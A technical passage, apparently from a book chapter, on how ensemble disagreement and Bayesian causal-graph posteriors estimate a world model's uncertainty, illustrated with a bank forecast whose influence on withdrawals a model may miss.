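*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it marks that state-action pair as unknown. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads to a permanent halt with a large negative reward. On several tasks, the policy's real performance rose almost steadily with this safeguard, whereas without it performance got worse after a few hundred rounds of improvement inside the model.

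Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to an uncertainty estimate u. They prove that if u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. A planner that maximises it therefore can't profit from the model's mistakes. But they had no estimate with that property. In practice they set u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. (The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual penalty in methods of this type as ensemble disagreement, but the original penalty used the members' noise predictions.)

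The penalty helped a great deal anyway. In one task, the data showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the system had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The system scored 2,531 with the penalty, while the method it was based on, which has no penalty, scored 14. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of this approach, which penalises epistemic uncertainty, to real robots.

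The proof covers any model error, including a missing arrow, as long as u is large enough. For the path-cutting objective, it therefore matters whether u grows when an arrow is missing.

### An ensemble that agrees on the wrong answer

In the bank example, withdrawals equal 0.6X + 0.3F + noise, and the forecaster has published 0.6X plus a small random amount with standard deviation 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the noise in withdrawals now has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.6. The system has 10,000 records, and the correct path-cut forecast is 0.6X.

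Suppose every member of an ensemble has the form Y = cX + noise, with no arrow from F. The standard error of c is the noise divided by the square root of the number of records, or 1/100 = 0.01, so the members' slopes cluster near 0.78 and differ by about 0.01. The members have no path from F to cut, so their path-cut slope is also 0.78. This is wrong by 0.18, which is 18 times the spread.

A second ensemble includes the arrow and fits Y = aX + bF + noise. With the larger noise, the earlier formula gives standard errors of about 0.06 for a and 0.1 for b, but a + 0.6b is still accurate to about 0.01.

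| | Arrow missing in every member | Arrow present in every member |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of withdrawals under the old forecaster | 0.78, spread 0.01 | 0.78, spread 0.01 |
| Path-cut slope, 10,000 records (correct answer 0.60) | 0.78, spread 0.01 | about 0.60, spread 0.06 |
| Path-cut slope, a million records | 0.78, spread 0.001 | about 0.60, spread 0.006 |

The ensemble with the wrong graph looks six times as certain as the one with the right graph. A supervisor who picks the ensemble with less disagreement, or accepts only ensembles with disagreement below 0.03, will therefore choose the one with the wrong graph. More records make this worse in one respect, because they reduce that ensemble's disagreement without improving its estimate.

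Penalising disagreement doesn't help either when the members lack the arrow. They predict the same withdrawals whatever the forecaster publishes, so their disagreement is the same for every forecast and the penalty can't change which forecast scores best. In the ensemble with the arrow, disagreement depends on the forecast, which gives useful information about a parametric error. For X = 1, disagreement is about 0.01 at a forecast of 0.6, which is typical of the records, and about 0.14 at a forecast of 2.

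The members' noise estimates, which MOPO uses, don't reveal that F is missing either. Leaving out F increases the apparent noise variance by the variance of F's random part times the square of its effect. The increase is 0.3² × 0.1², or 0.0009, on a variance of 1. This is too small to detect with 10,000 records, which leave the variance estimate uncertain by about 0.014.

Exact Bayesian inference gives the same result. With a broad prior on c, the posterior is centred near 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The calculation is correct under the model's assumption that forecasts have no influence, but that assumption is false.

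Total error comes from noise, variance between possible fits, and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over all those fits. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate at most the variance part of epistemic uncertainty. In their main example, ten networks learn a curve that oscillates steeply at one end, where there is almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, keeps all the networks from following the oscillations. The networks disagree little there, and the ensemble's noise estimate is high because their predicted variance absorbs their shared error.

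They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, through held-out data or domain expertise. Held-out data would reveal the bias for the oscillating curve but not for the bank, because 0.78X fits held-out records from the old forecaster as well as it fits the training records. Detecting the bank model's bias would therefore require domain expertise, such as knowing that depositors read the forecast.

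### Networks that receive the forecast as an input

One possible objection is that nobody would build a world model with a single coefficient. A fully connected neural network that receives both X and F does not exclude the arrow between forecast and withdrawals. Members of an ensemble of such networks may divide the combined effect of 0.78 between X and F differently, and their disagreement about what happens at F = 0 would then reveal the problem.

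Whether ensemble members disagree depends heavily on training. In the simplest network, aX + bF, if F was always exactly 0.6X in the records, every pair of weights with a + 0.6b = 0.78 fits them equally well. Gradient descent can change the weights only in the direction (1, 0.6), because every training input is a multiple of that vector. Any difference between members at right angles to that direction therefore remains after training.

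With the data held fixed, the members all finish near a = 0.574 and b = 0.344 if they start with weights near zero. If their starting weights instead have a standard deviation of 1, their path-cut slopes scatter around 0.574 with a standard deviation of about 0.51. Adding a little weight decay, a common regulariser that shrinks weights during training, brings the slopes close together again.

The members' agreed slope of 0.574 is close to the correct 0.6 only by luck. If depositors ignored forecasts and the true slope on X were 0.78, the records would look the same and the members would again agree on 0.574. The agreed slope also depends on the forecast's units. Recording F in units a tenth as large, which makes each value ten times as big, leads members that start near zero to agree on a path-cut slope of 0.02.

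Randomness in training also matters a lot in deep networks, though their behavior is less simple. Jiménez and colleagues point out that an ensemble whose members share one dataset and differ only in their random seeds shows only the variation due to training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on several deep-learning tasks, variation due to training is larger than variation due to data sampling. Bootstrapping adds some of the variation that seed-only ensembles miss, but in Jiménez and colleagues' experiments the bootstrapped ensembles still understated the total.

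Starting ensemble members from different weights doesn't guarantee that their predictions will differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process data arranged as nodes and links. Members with different weights ended up computing nearly the same function, and they still agreed on inputs that had shifted from the training distribution, where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, warns that when members are highly correlated, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is low even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

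Disagreement about the forecast's influence is a good reason to distrust the path-cut answer, but agreement is only weak evidence that the data are enough to determine that influence.

### How large models come to omit an arrow

A large network can also lose the arrow altogether, in at least three ways.

- **Unrecorded variables.** The bank's database may hold balances and withdrawals but not the forecasts that were public at the time. Every member then trains on the same incomplete columns, and resampling the rows can't restore a missing one.
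- **Compressed latent states.** Many world models first encode images or long records into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and make predictions from that. An encoder that keeps only what improves prediction has little reason to keep F, because the part of F that X does not already determine explains just 0.0009 of the variance in withdrawals. If the members share an encoder, they all lose F.
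- **Sparsity masks.** Some models learn a mask that switches off inputs of little predictive value. If the training objective charges more than 0.0009 in squared error for each arrow, it removes F → Y. The arrow is worth so little because the old forecaster rarely departed from 0.6X, even though its effect on withdrawals is half as strong as that of X.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble in a similar situation. In their simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a surface. A fixed image encoder converts each frame into features, and the ensemble's three separately trained networks all use these features to predict those of the next frame. Friction was the same throughout the training data.

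Partway through 200 test runs, the floor became slippery, so the block kept sliding after a push. The error in the block's predicted position one step ahead rose to 2.79 times its value in the same runs without the change, while disagreement among the ensemble's models fell to 0.77 times its value. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual value, higher than under any physical change tested.

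The encoder's features preserved the block's position, which a small additional network could read to within 2.7 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide. The predictors also received three consecutive frames, enough to infer the block's motion. But when Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, removing all signs of motion, the prediction error changed by at most a few per cent. In causal terms, the ensemble members had no effective arrow from the block's motion to its next position.

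The same explanation also fits the bank. On the normal floor, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the current frame and the action almost determined the next frame, and motion added almost no information. Likewise, a forecast that nearly always equals 0.6X adds almost no information once X is known. Omitting it barely increases error in training but causes large errors once the world or the forecaster changes.

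Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this, because the members' predictions don't depend on the relevant information. That seems right if the members differ only in their starting weights, but Khan and Šiljak did not test members with different encoders, some of which might have learned to use motion. The experiment also covers only one task. Its three members were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they were based on, but short training is not the explanation, because the published model ignored the block's motion too.

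On the slippery floor, the gap between each prediction and the outcome did rise, to 2.08 times its usual value. The equivalent for the bank is the drift in the slope between refits, which shrinks as the forecasts settle.

### Shared errors in imagined futures

The slippery-floor test involved predicting one step ahead. Planners usually simulate many steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this repeated prediction in the type of latent model used by Dreamer, a system that trains its policy on imagined experience.

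They trained two versions of the model on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds for each task. Alongside each model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. They chose starting states from the model's runs, using those with the least ensemble disagreement as familiar cases and those with the most as unfamiliar ones. The model predicted 50 steps from each starting state. They then ran the same actions in the real simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the model's predictions.

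The errors grew over the 50 steps from both kinds of start. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar starts, it began high, as it should, but soon fell to the familiar level while the errors in body position were still growing. The model also consistently overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined sequences drift towards latent states that were common in training, where the five networks agree and where, in these tasks, rewards tended to be high. Their evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and they describe it as qualitative.

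The five networks all learn to predict latent states produced by one shared model. Their agreement shows that they have learned that model's transitions well, but it doesn't reveal the model's errors. This problem might arise often with a path-cutting objective. To compute the default outcome for a weak bank, the system has to simulate a weak bank with the default forecast of 0, a combination that the old forecaster almost never produced. If the simulated months drift back towards familiar ones, the ensemble could assign high confidence to a future that effectively no longer reflects that forecast.

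This drift did not occur in the block-pushing model, where Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept growing over 50 steps. Disagreement still became less useful, as its rank correlation with physical error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. The default forecast is also an action that the usual policy would not choose.

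Vakalis also tested whether a model that encodes a variable correctly can predict the effects of an intervention. In three models of the simulated cheetah, a simple readout could recover the body's current speed from the latent state. Yet the models' predictions of how a different action would change that speed were worse than predicting no change. Finding F in a latent state therefore doesn't show that the model has learned F's influence.

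### When uncertainty thresholds work

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for ensemble uncertainty. The method uses the model only where disagreement between ensemble members is below a threshold, and stops an imagined sequence when it leaves that region. It also stops the sequence when the uncertainty accumulated over many steps exceeds a second threshold. Inside the trusted region, it treats the members' predictions as noisy measurements of the same truth and merges them into one estimate.

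With this method, a small self-balancing robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. A related method for safe exploration had about a hundredth as many failures as earlier approaches that limit only the average number of failures.

As Frauenknecht and colleagues state, these results depend on the model having enough capacity to represent the real dynamics and on the ensemble being unbiased within the trusted region. Both conditions are reasonable for a robot whose recorded state describes its own motion. Driving the robot also corrects many of the model's errors, because if the policy exploits a mistake in the model, the next batch of real data comes from the situations where the model was wrong.

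The bank with the missing arrow fails the second condition. Merging five slopes near 0.78 gives another slope near 0.78, and a disagreement of 0.01 would put it well inside the trusted region. Retraining on new data moves the slope further from the correct value, to 0.857. Frauenknecht and colleagues leave latent models to future work, noting that they behave fundamentally differently from models of directly measured states.

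An ensemble can cover a possible omission if its designer makes the members differ on it. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) does this for unrecorded common causes. It trains several world models that reproduce the same records but have different priors and architectures. It then uses the variance in their estimates of a policy's value as a separate measure of uncertainty.

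For the bank, three members could fix the forecast's influence at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Their slopes on X would then be about 0.78, 0.60 and 0.42. If the old forecaster had always published exactly 0.6X, all three would fit the records equally well, but their path-cut forecasts would range from 0.42X to 0.78X. The width of that range depends entirely on which members the designer included, and the ensemble does not show how probable each one is.

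## How a probability distribution over causal graphs is learned

Bayesian methods can supply the probabilities that such an ensemble lacks. They start with a probability for each candidate causal graph and update it according to how well the graph predicted the data. The updated probabilities are called the graph posterior. For the bank, the posterior would give a probability that the arrow F → Y exists.

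### The joint posterior

Let G be a causal graph, θ its mechanism parameters and D the recorded data. A Bayesian model describes how all three could have arisen. It draws a graph with probability P(G), then parameters for that graph with probability P(θ | G), and then data with probability P(D | G, θ). The product of these is the probability of all three together. Dividing it by P(D), the overall probability of the data, gives the probability of the graph and parameters given the data. Since P(D) is the same for every graph, we can leave it out and write

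P(G, θ | D) ∝ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) P(G).

To get the probability of a graph alone, we average over its parameters:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) P(G), where P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) dθ.

The marginal likelihood, P(D | G), measures how well the graph predicted the data on average over the parameter values the prior allowed. This is a harder test than fitting the data with the best parameter values. *Moment Matters* (Chikahara, 2026) points out that the integral for this average is tractable only for restrictive models, such as linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, and that relying on such a model can give inaccurate results when its assumptions are false.

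Under the usual priors, a graph's score is a product of one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable and its parents. Adding an arrow into Y therefore changes only the factor for Y. Nearly every method below relies on this.

### Why extra arrows cost something

Take two variables, both recorded n times, and compare the graph with no arrow to the graph X → Y. In the second graph Y = wX + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the prior for w is a standard normal distribution. If X is standardised and the best-fitting strength is ŵ, the marginal likelihood of the graph with the arrow, divided by that of the graph without it, is approximately

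exp(nŵ²/2) / √n.

The numerator measures how much the arrow improves the fit, and the denominator is the penalty for including it. The model with the arrow spreads its prior probability over strengths from roughly −2 to 2, but n records are compatible only with a range about 1/√n wide, so most of that probability is on strengths that don't fit the data. This produces the penalty, so no separate one for complexity is needed. With 1,000 records and ŵ = 0, the ratio is 32 to 1 against the arrow. With ŵ = 0.1, it is about 4.7 to 1 in favour, which gives the arrow a probability of 82% if the two graphs started out equally likely.

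Many researchers penalise extra arrows anyway, through the prior P(G). *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a uniform prior over graphs puts almost all its weight on dense graphs, because there are so many of them. The paper's sparse prior divides a graph's probability by the number of variables once for each arrow. In a world model with 20 variables, this changes the odds on our arrow from 4.7 to 1 in favour to 4.3 to 1 against, so its probability falls from 82% to 19%.

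More data can undo this. With 2,000 records and the same ŵ, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of the arrow even under the sparse prior. But an influence path may be a chain of several weak arrows, and all of them have to be there. Suppose a forecast affects newspaper coverage, coverage affects depositors' mood, and mood affects withdrawals, with each arrow as weak as the one above and supported by 1,000 records. If the direction of each arrow is known, the posterior treats the three as independent. The whole chain then has a probability of 56% without the sparse prior and 0.7% with it. So a prior that looks like harmless tidiness can all but delete the path that the designer wanted to cut. (The bank's own arrow F → Y is harder to detect than these, because F nearly duplicates X.)

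### How many graphs there are

Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 possible graphs. Two of these are loops, leaving 25 directed acyclic graphs (causal graphs without loops). The number grows extremely fast as variables are added.

| Variables | Graphs without loops | Graphs if the order of the variables is known |
|---|---|---|
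| 3 | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | 543 | 64 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 4 × 10¹³ |

Nikzad and Koivisto (2026) report in *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* that computing the full posterior is feasible only for up to five variables. Exact algorithms can compute the probability of a single arrow for up to about 25 variables. For larger graphs, researchers use approximations.

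Knowing the order of the variables makes the graph easier to learn, because arrows can then only point from earlier variables to later ones, so no loop can form. *Restricted Search Space Graph MCMC via Birth-Death Processes* (Greenberg, Campbell and Craiu, 2026) describes the remaining task as variable selection, which means choosing which inputs help to predict an output.

In a dynamics model, time puts the variables in order. Suppose the bank's model has X, F and Y for this month and again for next month, and allows arrows only from this month to the next. There are nine possible arrows and so 512 possible graphs, compared with 3,781,503 loop-free graphs on the same six variables. The system can also choose each variable's parents separately. Each of next month's three variables has eight possible sets of parents, so the system has to score only 24 sets instead of 512 graphs.

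This shortcut can miss a forecast's influence on its outcome. If depositors react within days, the forecast and the withdrawals it causes fall in the same monthly record. A model that allows arrows only from one month to the next cannot represent that influence, regardless of the data. The designer has to record events at shorter intervals, or allow arrows within a month and fix their order (weakness, then forecast, then withdrawals).

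### Graphs that passive data cannot separate

Let X have variance 1 and let Y = 0.6X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.64. Then Y also has variance 1, and the covariance is 0.6. Reversing the arrow gives a second model, in which Y has variance 1 and X = 0.6Y + noise, again with noise of variance 0.64. The variances and covariance are the same in both models. If all the variables are Gaussian with mean 0, these numbers determine the joint distribution, so no amount of passive data can distinguish the models. Their predictions differ only for interventions. Setting X to 1 raises the average of Y to 0.6 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

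Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they are compatible with exactly the same probability distributions. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published the standard test for this in 1990, and *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) restates it. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents are not linked, as in X → Z ← Y. By this test, the 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes.

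The common scoring formulas give Markov equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood, so their relative probability stays where the prior set it, however much data is added. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) shows this with 1,000 simulated records from a linear Gaussian model in which X causes Y. The method put 83.2% of its probability on the correct direction when the prior strongly favoured that direction, and 84.7% on the wrong direction when the prior strongly favoured the wrong one.

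Time order and experiments break such ties, and so can assumptions about the mechanisms. For instance, if we assume the mechanisms are nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise, the direction is identifiable, meaning that enough passive data would determine it. Zinage repeated the test in this setting. The wrong prior no longer produced the wrong arrow, but 86.4% of the probability went to there being no arrow at all. These numbers come from an approximation, and an exact posterior might have kept the arrow. Still, the result suggests that a mistaken belief about direction may leave no path to cut.

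### Walking through the graphs

The oldest family of approximations is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which dates from the 1990s for causal graphs. It takes in the data, a prior and a scoring formula. It starts from some graph, often the empty one, and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding, deleting or reversing one arrow. If the new graph is at least as probable as the old one, the sampler moves to it. If the new graph is less probable, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. (When proposals in one direction are more common than in the other, the ratio includes a correction.)

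For the arrow with odds of 4.7 to 1, the sampler always accepts a proposal to add it and accepts a proposal to delete it about 21% of the time. In the long run, 82% of the visited graphs contain the arrow, which matches the probability implied by those odds. The sampler outputs a long list of graphs, and the share of them that contain an arrow is the estimate of that arrow's probability.

The theory guarantees correct results only if the chain runs long enough. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) warn in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the time needed to cross between two groups of probable graphs can grow exponentially if the groups lie far apart, with only improbable graphs between them.

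Friedman and Koller's order sampler (2003) makes larger jumps by moving between orderings of the variables and adding up the scores of all the graphs that fit each ordering. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that this changes the prior. With two variables, the empty graph fits both orderings while X → Y fits only one, so the empty graph is counted twice. The prior therefore favours sparse graphs, which raises the risk of missing arrows.

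Another way to save time is to run quick statistical tests first and drop unpromising arrows from the search. Greenberg and colleagues derive bounds on the resulting error and find that it is negligible in some cases and large in others. A dropped arrow has a probability of exactly zero from then on, and such tests are likely to miss weak influence paths. Their own sampler adds and removes candidate arrows as it runs, so it can correct early mistakes.

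Nikzad and Koivisto published the most recent benchmark in October 2026. They drew 10,000 records from each of three standard networks and ran each sampler ten times for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours. The table below shows the largest difference between any two runs in the share of sampled graphs that contained a given arrow. A value of 0 means that every arrow had the same share in all ten runs, and 1.00 means that some arrow was in every graph from one run and in none from another.

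| Sampler | 56 variables | 223 variables | 441 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-arrow moves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gibby, a 2025 sampler, with one move upgraded | 1.00 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| New block move | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of the new moves | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

The single-arrow sampler took more than a trillion steps on each network and still produced contradictory results. The new move selects up to ten variables, removes all the arrows into them and draws new parents for each in turn, favouring high-scoring parents. Whether the new graph is accepted depends on the probability of the reverse move, calculated with the variables in reverse order. Using the reverse order favours proposals that swap causes and effects, which ordinary samplers tend to reject.

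This is real progress, but the conditions were favorable because the prior ruled out any set of parents larger than the largest in the true network, a size nobody would know in practice. Agreement between runs also can't prove that they found all the probable graphs. Nikzad and Koivisto say they saw no failures of the new move but can't guarantee that it won't fail on other data, and they recommend the mixture as the more robust choice.

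Even a perfect sampler only reproduces the posterior, which may give the true graph a lower probability than other graphs. When Nikzad and colleagues ran their samplers on 1,000 records from large networks, the samplers quickly reached graphs that scored higher than the graph that had generated the data.

### Sliding towards a graph

From 2018, researchers tried giving each possible arrow a number between 0 and 1, instead of marking it present or absent, so that a computer could improve a graph in small steps by following a gradient. DiBS, from 2021, is the best-known Bayesian method of this kind. It takes data and a prior and keeps a fixed number of "particles", each of which encodes a set of arrow probabilities. Every step pulls the particles towards graphs with high posterior probability and pushes them away from one another, so that they don't all end up in the same place. A penalty discourages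 loops, and at the end each particle yields a graph.

*Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) lists the drawbacks. Some of the graphs may contain loops, because the method only penalizes them. The user must also choose the number of graphs before training and can't draw more later. BCD Nets, a 2021 method, rules out loops by learning an ordering of the variables together with the arrows that fit it, but it works only for linear Gaussian models.

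The push between particles often doesn't spread them widely enough. In *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that DiBS always gave a much narrower spread of graphs than the true posterior. On one type of network with few records, it returned graphs with no arrows at all, which they attribute to its prior outweighing the data. A designer who trusted that output would conclude that there were no arrows to cut.

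### Building a graph arrow by arrow

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that learns to build objects step by step, producing each finished object with probability proportional to a given reward. In 2022, Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied this to causal graphs in DAG-GFlowNet. The network starts with a graph with no arrows. At each step, it either adds one arrow that doesn't create a loop or stops and outputs the graph. The reward for graph G is P(D | G) P(G), so a perfectly trained network samples from the posterior over graphs.

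Training works by enforcing a balance condition on every possible step from a graph G to a graph G′ with one more arrow:

reward(G′) × P(back from G′ to G) × P(stop at G) = reward(G) × P(step from G to G′) × P(stop at G′).

The backward probability is needed because the same graph can be built in several ways. In a graph with two arrows, either arrow could have been added last, so the backward step that removes it gets a probability of one half.

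Suppose there are two variables, X and Y, and the rewards are 1 for the empty graph and 2 for each of X → Y and Y → X. The network should stop at once with probability 0.2 and add each arrow with probability 0.4. After adding one arrow it must stop, because adding the other would make a loop. The left side of the condition is 2 × 1 × 0.2 and the right side is 1 × 0.4 × 1, so both equal 0.4. Training changes the network's probabilities until the two sides match as closely as possible at every step.

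Unlike a Markov chain, a trained network draws each graph independently, so it can't get stuck near an earlier one. But it has to learn probabilities for an enormous number of partial graphs, and it can get them wrong. Nikzad and colleagues compared one such network, DAG-GFlowNet, with Markov chain samplers on small benchmarks with known exact answers. DAG-GFlowNet did reasonably well in some runs on the easiest benchmark and was generally unreliable on the rest. The arrow probabilities from Gibby, one of the Markov chain samplers, quickly approached the exact ones.

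A path-cut forecast needs the strength of each arrow, which DAG-GFlowNet doesn't learn. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues added a distribution over the parameters of a linear Gaussian model, which include these strengths. Their method alternates between training the GFlowNet on the current parameters and updating the parameters with graphs sampled from it. To keep the update simple, all graphs that contain a given arrow share one estimate of its strength.

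This shortcut would be a serious problem for the bank. As before, X → Y should have a strength of 0.78 in a graph that lacks F → Y and 0.6 in a graph that has it. Suppose half of the sampled graphs contain F → Y. With plenty of records from the same forecaster, the published update formulas give X → Y a strength of about 0.775 in both kinds of graph, and F → Y only about 0.016. The path-cut forecast is then about 0.775X whichever graph is right, so keeping both graphs doesn't improve the forecast. Such a weak arrow also adds little to the reward, so the next round of training would tend to make it rarer in the sampled graphs. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that sharing parameters biases their results, and say the method should ideally learn separate parameters for each graph.

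In tests on simulated networks with 100 records each, the method was competitive with earlier methods on 5 and 20 variables and less so on 50. Every arrow in those networks had a strength of at least 0.5, either positive or negative, because the method assumes that arrows are strong compared with the noise. The bank's influence path has a strength of 0.3, which is weaker than any arrow in the tests.

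### Letting the arrows depend on one another

Many of these approximations treat each arrow as independent of the others, so they can't represent a posterior in which the data support either of two arrows but not both. Zinage's SVI-DAG, whose latest results date from August 2026, is designed to represent such a posterior. Its inputs are the data and a prior probability for each arrow.

1. Draw an ordering of the variables from a set of particles that repel one another, as in DiBS.
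2. Pass random numbers through a neural network that depends on the ordering, to get a probability for each arrow. Because the same network produces all of them, the arrows can vary together.
3. Decide which arrows exist, and discard any that point backwards in the ordering. No loop can remain.
4. Give the finished graph to another network, which outputs a distribution over the mechanism parameters for that particular graph.
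5. Adjust everything to increase a lower bound on the log probability of the data.

Step 4 avoids the problem of shared strengths. What comes out is a sampler that can produce any number of graphs with their mechanisms.

Zinage compared it with five earlier methods on a standard set of 7,466 laboratory measurements of 11 molecules in human cells. Biologists have agreed on 18 arrows between these molecules. In the table, "changes needed" is the average number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the agreed graph. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that were reported. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a true arrow a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing would score 50%.

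| Method | Changes needed | F1 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVI-DAG (2026) | 25.7 | 29.0 | 58.2 |
| ProDAG (2024) | 19.7 | 14.3 | 53.0 |
| BayesDAG (2023) | 28.7 | 26.8 | 62.2 |
| DDS (2022) | 24.6 | 23.2 | 51.4 |
| BCD Nets (2021) | 20.9 | 10.8 | 55.9 |
| DiBS (2021) | 40.7 | 27.8 | 65.6 |

No method is best on every measure, and none does well. An empty graph would need only 18 changes, fewer than the graphs any of the methods produce. Results improve if the scoring ignores differences between Markov equivalent graphs, with SVI-DAG's F1 rising to 54%. This suggests that the methods are better at finding links than their direction.

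Another of Zinage's tests matters more for a designer who wants to keep every plausible graph. On simulated linear networks with ten variables, Zinage listed all the graphs that were Markov equivalent to the true one and checked what share received any probability from the method. The average was 6%, and it fell to zero without the network that lets arrows vary together. This is partly because methods of this type are penalized heavily for putting probability on graphs that are unlikely under the true posterior, but very little for leaving out likely ones. The repelling particles are meant to counter that tendency, but evidently do so only partly.

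### How quickly the posterior settles

Suppose the computation were exact. Lungu, Shaska and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian causal discovery*, proved how fast the posterior then approaches certainty about the true graph. Their assumptions are strong:

- all mechanisms are linear, and every variable has independent Gaussian noise with the same known variance;
- the prior is uniform over graphs and Gaussian over the strengths of arrows;
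- the records are independent, and no arrow in the true graph is redundant.

If the true graph is maximal, meaning that any further arrow would create a loop, the total probability of the wrong graphs shrinks exponentially with the number of records, n. Otherwise it shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so at least about 1% remains after 10,000 records and 0.1% after a million. Superfluous arrows are slow to rule out because an arrow with a tiny strength is almost indistinguishable from no arrow. In their simulations with three variables, Lungu and colleagues used 50,000 records for a maximal graph and 15 million for a graph with a single arrow.

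This asymmetry helps path-cutting. The bank's true graph, with X → F, X → Y and F → Y, is maximal, so under these assumptions the probability of graphs without F → Y would fall exponentially fast as data accumulate. Only an influence path that doesn't exist would be slow to eliminate, and cutting such a path does little harm as long as its estimated strength is close to zero.

But "exponentially fast" can still take a long time. The rate depends on how much worse the best wrong graph predicts the data than the true graph does, and for a weak arrow the difference is tiny. The bank also breaks the theorem's assumption of equal noise, because its forecasts vary much less around 0.6X than withdrawals do around their own average. This assumption makes it possible to learn an arrow's direction from passive Gaussian data, and changing a variable's units can make it false.

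### Many best guesses are not a posterior

Bootstrapping produces a distribution over graphs with less computation. It resamples the records many times, finds the single best graph for each resample, and counts how often each arrow appears. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues include it among their methods because researchers use it widely, but they note that it is not strictly Bayesian.

The counts show how often the best graph would include an arrow if the data were slightly different, so they can differ from the arrow's posterior probability. For the weak arrow, with 1,000 records and ŵ = 0.1, the estimate varies between resamples with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the best graph includes the arrow whenever the estimate is above about 0.083. This happens in 70% of resamples, whereas the posterior probability is 82%. Under the sparse prior for 20 variables, the best graph includes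 the arrow in 33% of resamples, and the posterior probability is 19%.

The gap can be much wider for Markov equivalent graphs. If X → Y and Y → X have equal scores and the search program breaks ties in favour of whichever it tried first, every resample will add a graph with the same direction to the ensemble, even though the data don't favour either direction.

Using several candidate graphs is still better than relying on one. *cyclinbayes* (2026), a software package for Bayesian causal discovery, notes that graph posteriors often have several separate peaks, which makes any single choice of graph hard to defend. Lungu and colleagues generated 1,000 random models with four variables and another 1,000 with seven, drew ten records from each, and tried to detect which variables were linked. A detector based on the posterior was the most accurate, followed generally by two methods that resampled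 the data. The methods that returned a single graph were the least accurate.

### Checking a graph posterior

Researchers usually judge a learned posterior by drawing graphs from it and counting the arrows that differ from the true graph, as in the table of laboratory results above. To test whether this method is sound, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues simulated linear models with five variables, few enough to compute the true posterior exactly, and scored both the true posterior and several approximations on eight common measures.

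With only five records, the true posterior often scored worse than its approximations. Five records are compatible with many graphs, so the true posterior spreads its probability widely, and most graphs drawn from it differ from the true graph. An overconfident method scores better if it happens to favor the right graph. The usual measures also ranked the methods differently than a direct comparison with the true posterior did. With 100 records, the two rankings agreed much better, especially when the graph was identifiable. None of the methods closely matched the true posterior, even on five variables.

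The measures are therefore least reliable when many graphs remain plausible, which is when a designer would most want a posterior. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest instead judging a posterior by a task with a definite right answer, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. The bank could do this by publishing forecasts that do not follow from X and checking whether withdrawals respond as the posterior predicted.

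## What data cannot reveal about a forecast's influence

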